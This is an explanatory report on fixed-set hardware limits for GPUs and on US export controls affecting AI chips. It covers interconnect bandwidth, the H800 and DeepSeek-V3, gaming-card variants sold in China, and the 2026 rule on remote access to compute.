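# Fixed-set hardware limits on clustering consumer graphics cards

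## What graphics cards do in an AI cluster, and why their links matter

A fixed-set restriction is a limit built into a computer chip that lets it exchange data at full speed only with a group of devices the manufacturer chose in advance. Data moves far more slowly between the chip and any device outside the group. The US Commerce Department asked industry for designs of this sort in 2023, and RAND, a US policy research organisation, described one in 2024. No manufacturer has publicly reported building one.

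Graphics cards are the hard case for such a limit because the same cards that people buy to play games can also train AI models. The limit is meant to keep a card fully useful in a single computer but make it nearly useless in a cluster of ten thousand cards. Whether this is possible depends on how much data the chips in a cluster have to exchange, and how quickly.

### Two chips from one family

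A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. GPUs were originally built to draw images, which involves repeating one calculation for millions of pixels. Neural network computation is similarly repetitive. Most of it consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, as NVIDIA explains in its description of the Blackwell Ultra chip.

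NVIDIA sells its Blackwell generation of GPUs to both gamers and data centres. The top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, which it reads at 1,790 GB per second according to a retailer's specification sheet, Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*. Its data-centre relative, the B300 (the product name of Blackwell Ultra), has 288 GB, which it can read at 8,000 GB per second. The RTX 5090 fills two slots in a desktop computer, has sockets for monitors and draws up to 575 watts. The B300 is a module that draws up to 1,400 watts, and NVIDIA supplies it to server makers on boards of eight.

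The most important difference here is how the cards are linked. Each B300 has NVLink, NVIDIA's private high-speed connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists NVLink support as "No". The gaming card exchanges data only through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard slot that joins a card to the rest of its computer.

The gaming card is faster than a B300 at single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic. Its 21,760 cores each do two operations a cycle at 2.41 billion cycles a second, for a total of about 105 trillion operations a second, against 75 trillion for the B300. AI training mostly uses shorter, less precise numbers, and the B300 is much faster with those. NVIDIA's headline AI figures are 3,352 trillion operations a second for the card and 18,000 trillion for the B300.

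An eight-chip B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which works out at roughly $69,000 a chip. NVIDIA announced the RTX 5090 at $1,999, but AI companies' demand for components has since driven the price up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. By mid-November 2026, the cheapest cards at one large US retailer cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At that price, ten RTX 5090s cost about as much as one B300. Together they have slightly more memory than the B300 and nearly twice its headline AI speed, but they lack a fast way to work together.

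*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers have bought gaming cards in large numbers and connected them for AI training, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. The paper gives two possible motives: the cards may be cheaper, and they may fall outside export controls.

### Why one chip is not enough

A large model needs more memory than a single chip has, and would take too long to train on one. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, shows how much memory is needed. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, its latest correction, and running averages that determine the size of the next correction. The total is about 1,120 GB, enough to fill four B300s or 35 RTX 5090s before storing any intermediate results.

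Time is the tighter limit for the biggest models. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A B300 performs at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would need about 1,400 years to do that many. Ten thousand chips would need 51 days if every one ran at its theoretical peak and never waited for data. Real runs fall well short of that, so developers use more chips. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s, an earlier NVIDIA data-centre chip.

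### Three ways to divide the work

In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text. The training program measures the errors and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce those errors. The program then adjusts the parameters before the next step. Engineers can spread this work over many chips in three ways, each of which puts a different load on the links. The estimates below assume a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), at two bytes per number.

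**Data parallelism** gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. At the end of each step, the copies must average their gradients to stay identical, a process called gradient synchronisation. The gradient has one number for each parameter, so here it is 140 GB. With the usual method, each copy sends between 140 and 280 GB, depending on the number of copies. This is a lot of data, but the copies send it only once per step, and the amount doesn't depend on how much text each copy has processed.

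**Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different chips. The first chip runs the first few layers and passes the results to the second, and so on, then corrections travel back through the chips. Only the results at each boundary cross a link, about 67 MB forward and as much back for a passage of 4,096 tokens. Most of the slowdown comes from waiting, since a chip late in the line sits idle until work reaches it.

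**Tensor parallelism** splits individual layers across chips. Each chip multiplies its own part of the grid, and the chips must add up their partial results before the next operation. A standard arrangement requires this four times per layer, or 320 times for each passage. With eight chips, each one sends about 38 GB for the same 4,096 tokens. Eight B300s at peak speed could do the arithmetic for that passage in about a tenth of a second. The exchanges would take around 0.04 seconds over NVLink, but 0.6 seconds over the type of PCIe link on a gaming card, which would leave the chips idle most of the time.

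Large training runs combine all three. Engineers usually limit tensor parallelism to chips that share NVLink, and use the slower network between servers for the other two.

### How fast the links are

The table gives speeds in each direction. NVIDIA adds both directions together when it quotes NVLink and PCIe speeds, so the table's figures for those links are half of NVIDIA's. The network speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, which lists 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second per chip. The home connection is assumed to be a one-gigabit line, but many homes upload far more slowly.

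| Link | GB/s each way | Time to send a 140 GB gradient |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 5, between B300s | 900 | 0.16 seconds |
| PCIe Gen 6, B300 to its host computer | 128 | 1.1 seconds |
| Data-centre network, per B300 | 100 | 1.4 seconds |
| PCIe Gen 5, RTX 5090 to its host computer | 64 | 2.2 seconds |
| Home internet, one-gigabit line | 0.125 | 19 minutes |

NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, doubles the NVLink figure and is now ramping into full production.

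The case for a fixed-set restriction rests on the gap between the last row and the others. Games and AI models run at home on one card need the fast slot inside their own computer and an ordinary internet connection. Unlike a training cluster, they don't need to send 100 GB a second to another machine. A limit set somewhere in that gap could, in principle, cripple the cluster without the gamer noticing.

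The restriction would affect tensor parallelism most and data parallelism least, because in data parallelism, copies of a model can work for a long time between exchanges. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone could use data parallelism to split one training run between supposedly separate groups of chips, and that methods for training over slow connections are improving. The restriction is also harder to apply to gaming cards. On a B300, a designer could restrict the NVLink ports and leave the connection to the host computer alone. But an RTX 5090 sends data to a card in another building through the same slot that carries game textures, so restricting that slot could also affect games.

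### How a chip would recognise its partners

The fixed set is the group of devices, chosen in advance, that may exchange data with one another at full speed. The outside-bandwidth cap limits how fast any of them, or the whole group, may exchange data with everything else. A designer has to choose both the size of the set and the cap. A large set with a tight cap is a capable small cluster that is hard to join to others. If the cap is loose, people can combine many sets, however small each one is.

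To apply the limit, a chip needs a reliable way to identify which other chips belong to its fixed set. The designs use a root of trust for this, because anyone could copy a serial number. A root of trust is a protected part of the chip that holds a secret key and confirms the chip's identity and its firmware (the built-in software that controls it). The secret key never leaves the chip. The manufacturer can freely share a matching public key, which lets others check anything the secret key has signed.

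In attestation, a device uses that key to prove facts about itself. It measures its own state, such as which firmware it is running, and signs the result. The recipient checks the signature against the public key. Under a fixed-set limit, two chips could do this when they first connect. If each found the other on its list, they would open the link fully; otherwise, they would apply the cap. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip should stop working if it detects altered firmware or an extra device in its group. Features like these, which enforce or verify rules about a chip's use from within the hardware, are called hardware-enabled mechanisms.

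Checking identities once may not be enough, because someone could let two genuine devices connect and then divert the link. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves the chip, so that only a device with the right key can read it. They noted that the H100 could already encrypt its PCIe traffic and that NVLink would probably need similar circuits. NVIDIA now lists built-in NVLink protection, with almost no loss of speed, as a feature of its Blackwell data-centre chips. Some of the necessary technology therefore exists, though NVIDIA built it to protect customers' data and models from theft.

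### What the law counts as a supercomputer

US export rules rate individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. TPP does not include link speed. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second scores 8,000, as does one that performs 500 trillion sixteen-bit operations. Weighting by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score merely by quoting a different number format.

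The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, also defines a supercomputer in them as a computing system with a combined theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit) or 200 in single precision, in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. The space is enough for 400 server racks of the size the agency gives as an example.

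About 1,900 RTX 5090s, or fewer than five per rack, would reach the single-precision threshold. It would take nearly 2,700 B300s, because the gaming card is faster at that precision. The definition can therefore cover a warehouse of gaming cards, though it may not cover the same cards spread over several distant sites, since they would not fit in the space it allows.

The thresholds do not mention link speed either. An accompanying note says that a supercomputer typically has thousands of "closely coupled" cores, but this is not a requirement. The rules address the connection between machines through the word "system", which they define as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function". On a plain reading, 2,000 gaming computers in one hall become a supercomputer when they start to train a single model, but not while 2,000 people play games on them. A fixed-set restriction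 would aim to make the joint work too slow to be worth doing, without changing the computers' theoretical capacity.

Which clusters count as unauthorised depends on who makes the rule. An export authority cares about where chips go and who uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified its controls by citing the risk that advanced chips and supercomputers would help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. An American company that builds the same cluster at home does not raise that concern. A national regulator might require a permit for any cluster above a certain size, whoever owns it. A treaty could apply the limit to governments too.

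If the factory fixes the set permanently, nobody can grant an exception later, so a buyer with permission to build a large cluster needs different chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips, which a regulator or other trusted body could raise for approved owners. The same product could then serve buyers with and without that permission. But someone would need the authority to change the limit on chips that other people own, and an attacker who could forge that authority could also raise the limit.

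## The 2022 limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth and the chips built to meet it

US export controls have already tested slower links in practice. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with high chip-to-chip bandwidth. NVIDIA responded by making versions of its data-centre GPUs with slower links but nearly the same computing power, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on about two thousand of them. The limit was far milder than the cap in a fixed-set design, and it slowed different links.

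### Two thresholds, both required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China only if the chip crossed two thresholds. The agency presumed that it would refuse most applications.

One threshold, for links, covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB per second. The total included every input and output, in both directions, except traffic with volatile memory (the chip's working memory). The other, for arithmetic, was a score of 4,800 or more on an earlier version of total processing performance, which also multiplied speed by bit length.

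Without the word "programmable", a manufacturer could have met the limit by shipping a full-speed chip with a setting that slowed the links, and the buyer could have changed the setting back.

The rule covered only chips that crossed both the bandwidth and the performance thresholds, so a chip with slow links was exempt however fast its arithmetic was. Gaming cards without NVLink were far below the bandwidth limit. Even the RTX 5090, released later, has a PCIe Gen 5 link that carries only 128 GB a second in both directions combined.

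A limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth suited the agency's aim of restricting China's access to supercomputers and advanced AI, because both need many chips working together. Slower links reduce the benefit of each added chip.

### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA's A100, its leading data-centre chip when it came out in 2020, was just over both thresholds. Its successor, the H100, was well over them. For the Chinese market, NVIDIA made the A800 and H800, which did the arithmetic used for AI as fast as the originals but had slower NVLink connections.

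| Chip | NVLink, GB/s both ways | PCIe, GB/s both ways | Total (limit 600) | Arithmetic score (limit 4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 | 4,992 |
| A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | about 15,800 |
| H800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | about 15,800 |

The H800 also kept the H100's memory capacity, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives as 80 GB. But *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that NVIDIA reduced its double-precision (64-bit) performance. This reduction matters for scientific simulation but little for AI training.

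The slower NVLink affects tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips, more than other ways of dividing the work. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model split across eight chips, each chip sends about 38 GB for every 4,096 tokens. Eight H100s at peak speed would need about 0.22 seconds for the arithmetic and 0.08 seconds for the exchanges. On H800s the arithmetic would take just as long, but the exchanges would take 0.19 seconds. If the chips could not compute and communicate at the same time, the job would take about a third longer on H800s than on H100s.

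That is a real penalty, but a buyer could make up for it with more chips or better software. The H800's limit also applied inside the server, while the network that joins servers into a large cluster stayed as fast as before. Zhao and colleagues describe H800 servers with eight cards for InfiniBand (a high-speed data-centre network), one for each GPU, each carrying 50 GB a second in each direction. They present the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink, but NVIDIA's H100 servers also have eight cards of the same speed.

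### Why the threshold lasted only a year

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the chip-to-chip bandwidth threshold from its main controls on advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributed the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security.

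According to the new rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it had restricted. The agency cited public reporting, comments and the intelligence community as its sources, but that passage contains no measurements. The rough calculation above suggests that the judgement was reasonable, at least for the H800.

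The replacement thresholds use arithmetic speed, alone or combined with speed per unit of chip area, and both the A800 and the H800 exceed them. The agency included the area measure because it feared that buyers would get around a limit on individual chips by buying a larger number of smaller ones. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the workaround as taking chips and trying to "string them together" to achieve similar performance. The agency restricted the smaller chips as well, rather than relying on slow links to prevent this.

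The rule is inconsistent about whether it keeps the link measure. When a commenter asked for a definition of "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the measure's technical name, the agency replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry for advanced chips, but the entry no longer contains it. The press release also says that the agency removed the measure, so the reply may be left over from an earlier draft. A lower tier of controls, which covers exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, still has a link threshold of 150 GB a second.

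The agency still treats fast links as typical of a supercomputer. In reply to another comment, it explained that "closely coupled" cores are in one location and joined by a high-speed connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, and that computers connected over long distances through the internet do not fit its definition.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

More than a year after the Commerce Department dropped the threshold, DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a detailed account of training a large model on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 2.664 million for the main run, or about 54 days on the full cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. It reported performance comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude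 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. This reduces computation, but DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to the chips that held its experts and the results had to come back. Without special measures, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

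The engineers hid most of the delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe, which pairs two batches of work so that the chips can calculate with one while they exchange data for the other. DualPipe requires two copies of the model's parameters, though spreading the experts over so many chips kept the extra memory small. The engineers also wrote their own communication software, which occupied 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip.

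The engineers also changed the model to suit the network. They limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token's data crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside. They sent the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, which halved its volume, but kept the returning results at 16 bits for accuracy.

Finally, they avoided tensor parallelism during training. Zhao and colleagues say that it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink speed.

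Only the last of these measures is clearly a response to the slower NVLink. The others mainly reduce or hide traffic between servers, where an H100 cluster would have had the same InfiniBand speed. NVLink was not the main bottleneck in this design, even though the export rule had slowed it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that the same communication time would have allowed up to 13 experts per token instead of eight, which suggests that NVLink had capacity to spare.

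Zhao and colleagues report that the chips achieved about 44% of their theoretical 16-bit speed. This figure somewhat overstates the run's efficiency, because much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek did not report a matching run on H100s, so it is unknown exactly how much the slower NVLink slowed the run.

The result is still strong evidence that a mild limit on NVLink cannot keep a skilled team from training a leading model. It is weaker evidence about the largest runs. Training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the 250 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give. That is roughly a twenty-seventh of the 10²⁶ in the revoked US reporting rule. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed just over two thousand. Zhao and colleagues blame "policy and regulatory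 constraints", without saying which. The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the speed of the links between them.

### Slowing every chip's links, or only those outside a set

NVIDIA slowed the connection between an H800 and the seven other GPUs in its server. A fixed set would do roughly the opposite. If the set were one server, its eight chips would keep their full NVLink speed, and only traffic leaving the server would be capped. The table compares the two approaches, using a cap of 1 GB a second because the Commerce Department mentioned that figure in 2023. For simplicity, the table applies the cap to each chip.

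| System | GB/s each way inside the server | GB/s each way between servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 450 | 50 | 9 to 1 |
| H800 | 200 | 50 | 4 to 1 |
| H100 in an eight-chip fixed set | 450 | 1 | 450 to 1 |

DeepSeek's methods would not overcome a cap this tight. They worked because communication took about as long as computation, so the two could run at the same time. If the links between servers were 50 times slower, communication would take about 50 times as long as computation. The chips would spend nearly all their time waiting, and the 54-day run would take more than seven years.

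Using the finished model could also become much slower. Zhao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how fast a mixture-of-experts model can generate a reply when its experts sit on separate chips. The limit is 67 tokens a second with a 50 GB/s connection between chips, and about 1,200 with a 900 GB/s connection. The same formula gives fewer than 1.5 tokens a second at 1 GB/s.

These estimates assume that developers would keep the same design, but they would probably change it. If a fixed set contained 64 chips instead of eight, DeepSeek could keep all the expert traffic inside it. Only the data passed between groups of layers and the combined gradients would have to travel over the capped links between sets, and developers have ways to synchronise gradients less often. The effect of a tight cap therefore depends heavily on the size of the set, and the H800 case can't be used to test this.

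The H800 also shows why a uniform limit has to be mild. A chip that exchanged data with all other devices at 1 GB a second would work poorly in a single computer as well as in a cluster. Filling the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090 through its PCIe slot takes about half a second at full speed, but would take 32 seconds at 1 GB a second.

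## Gaming cards under US export rules, and their use for AI in China

The 2022 export rule did not cover gaming cards because their links were too slow to meet its bandwidth threshold. The Commerce Department dropped that threshold in October 2023, so arithmetic speed alone could make a chip subject to export controls, and NVIDIA's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, was fast enough. Since then, US rules have restricted gaming cards by speed, destination and user, but have not restricted how the cards connect to one another.

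### The 4,800 line and the exception above it

The 2023 rule puts advanced AI chips under export code 3A090. The code covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covers slower chips with high enough performance for their area, but only if their maker designed or marketed them for data centres. A gaming chip with a TPP below 4,800 is therefore exempt.

The RTX 4090 can perform roughly 660.6 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,285, about 10% above the US export-control threshold. An exporter would normally need a licence to send one to China.

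The Bureau of Industry and Security eased this with the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which took effect on 17 November 2023. It lets exporters notify the agency instead of applying for a licence, and it covers chips above 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed" for data centres. According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), since April 2024 the exporter has had to submit a notice and wait 25 days, after which the agency confirms that the exporter can use the exception and issues a number. There must also be a written purchase order.

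This procedure suits a large order from a known buyer better than sales through shops. In practice, the rule took the RTX 4090 off the ordinary Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* simply describes cards at least that powerful as banned from export to China since November 2023.

The test is based on what the maker intended, and a buyer can still put a gaming card in a server. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* that the agency's 2024 corrections did not clarify what "designed or marketed" means. The wording matters a great deal for cards just under the threshold. The RTX 4090 D, a slower version for China, has a TPP of about 4,710 on a chip of about 609 square millimetres, or 7.7 per square millimetre. The rule controls data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 per square millimetre,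 so NVIDIA would need a licence to sell the same chip for servers.

### The cards NVIDIA made for China

NVIDIA has made three reduced versions of its top gaming cards for China, which the table compares with the originals. The TPP figures are calculated from NVIDIA's advertised speeds. For the 50 series, those speeds are doubled by assuming that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a model. The export rules don't count this doubling, so the calculation halves the advertised speed before multiplying it by the bit length, which is four.

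| Card | TPP | Memory | Memory speed, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,010 |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,710 | 24 GB | 1,010 |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 32 GB | 1,790 |
| RTX 5090 D | about 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,790 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | about 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,340 |

NVIDIA switched off about a tenth of the chip's cores for the 4090 D, which also made it slightly slower in games. The 5090 D kept all 21,760 cores, and NVIDIA cut only its AI speed, so gamers lost very little.

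The US government tightened its rules soon after the 5090 D came out, and NVIDIA could no longer sell it in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia humilié ?*. NVIDIA then released the 5090 D V2, with a quarter less memory and a narrower memory bus. These cuts make the card less useful for AI because a model has to fit in memory, and a card generating text must read most of the model again for each new token. NVIDIA could not slow the card's NVLink connection, as it had with the H800, because the card had none.

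China added the V2 to a list of goods banned at customs on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. But the Chinese card maker Colorful denied that China had made any such decision. Mujtaba (2026) reported in June, in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, that the company was still making and selling the card.

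It is unclear which account was right. Both could have been, since a customs ban would not necessarily stop sales of cards already in the country. Either way, supply was tight by November. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, described both rented computing power abroad and export-compliant cards as running short.

### Rebuilding gaming cards for servers

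Chinese workshops have been converting gaming cards for AI since before 2025, by adding memory or changing the card's shape to fit in a server. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation first released as a video that August, found independent repair shops salvaging parts from dead boards and modifying banned GPUs by hand.

By May 2026 the same trade had extended to the V2, the card that NVIDIA had weakened for China. Telepolis' *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA* describes services that move the V2's chip to a new circuit board with modified firmware and up to 48 GB of memory, twice the V2's original amount and 50% more than an unrestricted RTX 5090 has. Tom's Hardware also reports such conversions, and says that the online retailer JD.com briefly listed the V2 on a page of GPUs for AI. Neither source gives the number of converted cards,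 which could be in the hundreds or many thousands.

Extra memory makes a cluster of gaming cards more practical. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 1,120 GB for training, which would take 47 cards with 24 GB each but only 24 cards with 48 GB. With fewer cards, less data has to cross the slow links between them.

The conversions also suggest that a fixed-set limit would have to be built into the GPU itself. Workshops can replace memory chips because they are separate parts on the circuit board. The reports do not describe anyone restoring the V2's AI speed or its wider memory connection, both of which depend on the GPU. If a card's identity or its list of permitted partners were stored elsewhere on the board, a workshop that already moves GPUs to new boards could probably replace that too. The modified firmware suggests that a limit enforced by firmware alone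 could also be bypassed.

### A forecast of a gaming-card stockpile

The most detailed public study of this problem is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. Written before 2025, it examines how much computing power Chinese buyers could accumulate by 2035 if they bought as many high-end gaming cards as possible. It draws on simulated purchases, a review of research on training with such cards, and interviews with experts in distributed computing.

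They considered three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** buyers import cards legally, but keep their purchases small enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if limits on Chinese chipmaking worked and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
- **Massive investment:** buyers spend heavily on legal imports and keep broad access to the market. IAPS called this implausible, because the US would probably respond, and treated it as an upper bound.
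- **Improved enforcement:** buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of their cards.

IAPS estimated that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly a factor of three. The cards would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and within five years to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. But they would not be enough to keep up with the leading developers, and would probably provide no more than about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

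Gaming cards were attractive because they were cheap. IAPS estimated that a high-end card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But it also estimated that a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times as fast in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035.

IAPS expected this speed gap to come mainly from slower arithmetic and memory. It listed driver software, the shape of the cards, and the lack of support and warranties as practical problems, but thought good engineers could manage them. It did not name slow links between cards as a main cause. If that is right, leaving NVLink off gaming cards does little to keep them out of clusters, and a restriction on links would have to be far tighter to make a difference.

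The study recommended keeping the distinction between gaming and data-centre chips for now, although it predicted that chip designers would exploit any technical definition. It identified no proposed definition robust enough to replace that distinction. It also recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security monitor where gaming cards go, refuse the exception to blacklisted buyers and for future cards well suited to large AI jobs, and require sellers to check their customers. Its recommendations for manufacturers included ending warranties and support for gaming cards in data centres in countries of concern, and designing the two kinds of chip to be more clearly distinct. A fixed-set restriction would be one way to make them more distinct, though the study's summary doesn't propose it.

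### How the forecast compares with events

Gaming cards have lost much of their price advantage. At its announced price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 would offer about 4.3 times as much TPP per dollar as a B300 at $69,000, which is within the range IAPS gave. At its November 2026 retail price of $6,599, it offers only about 1.3 times as much. Hardwareluxx's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* reports that the card's price in Europe has risen from about €2,099 to about €6,000, partly because the card is useful for AI. A stockpile of 100,000 cards would cost $660 million at the November price, compared with $200 million at the announced price.

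Measured by TPP, the performance gap has also widened faster than IAPS expected. An H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090, while a B300 has eight times the TPP of an RTX 5090. TPP is only a rough guide to training speed, and a B300 uses more than twice as much power as an RTX 5090. Still, matching the TPP of 12,400 B300s would take about 100,000 RTX 5090s, and an operator would have to house, cool and connect the extra cards.

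The biggest known smuggling cases mainly involve data-centre hardware. In October 2026, the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a Californian computer company over servers sent to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one alleged order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, which went to Malaysia and then to China. If each server held eight chips, the order had as much TPP as about 650 RTX 4090s. Tom's Hardware mentions a larger case, in which three employees of the server maker Supermicro are suspected of illegally shipping $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware.

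Gaming cards appear in criminal export cases. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* concerns tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that one shipment in December 2024 contained both H100s and RTX 4090s. There are also anecdotal reports of people buying used RTX 5090s in bulk in the United States, with cash and with testing equipment in their cars.

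At least one American retailer, Micro Center, has begun to check its customers. In October 2026, one of its branches asked the buyer of a computer with an RTX 5090 for photo identification, the place where the card would be installed and a signed promise not to export it. Hardwareluxx says that the law does not require the store's form, which follows recommendations the Bureau of Industry and Security made in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the form does not record the card's serial number, so it would be hard to match a card found in China to its buyer.

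IAPS thought demand for gaming cards would depend mostly on whether China could make enough good AI chips. The evidence on this is mixed. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA in market share in China, but this was partly because Beijing had kept NVIDIA's products out. The US government had approved exports of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, in late 2025. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, and the conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of each product to China to half the amount sold for use in the United States. Beijing still would not let its AI companies buy the H200.

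A larger market share is therefore a poor measure of whether Chinese developers have enough chips. Prices suggest that they do not. Downing reported in November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. In such a market, a rebuilt gaming card can be worth buying even if it is a poor substitute. Telepolis thought that some V2 cards might reach the grey market, especially if demand from smaller AI laboratories stayed high. Such purchases would be far smaller than the national stockpile that IAPS imagined. There is no public evidence of a Chinese supercomputer with hundreds of thousands of gaming cards.

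### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to prevent this by adding up computing power.

The rule requires exporters to get a licence for an advanced chip if they know it is going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The same requirement applies for companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and a company's country is determined by where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States.

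An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings, because the total also counts chips across "linked data centres". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that a physical or digital network joins into a single pool. The older definition of a supercomputer applies only to machines within a limited space.

The data-centre rule appears to cover the most powerful gaming cards. It applies to chips under code 3A090, except one subcategory, and the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 fall under the main part of that code because their TPP exceeds 4,800. The notification exception would not help an exporter here, because no licence exceptions apply to the rule unless the agency provides otherwise, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

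The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold. The data-centre figures come from National Law Review, and the others use the TPP values given above.

| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | about 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |

For comparison, the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million. They took 54 days, and an equally efficient cluster at the threshold would have needed almost five months. So the rule allows Chinese companies to rent a useful amount of computing power without a licence, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

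Cards just below 4,800 TPP seem to fall outside this licence requirement, even in large groups. About 2,550 RTX 4090 Ds would exceed 12 million aggregate TPP, but exporting them to a foreign data centre would not trigger the requirement because they are not covered chips.

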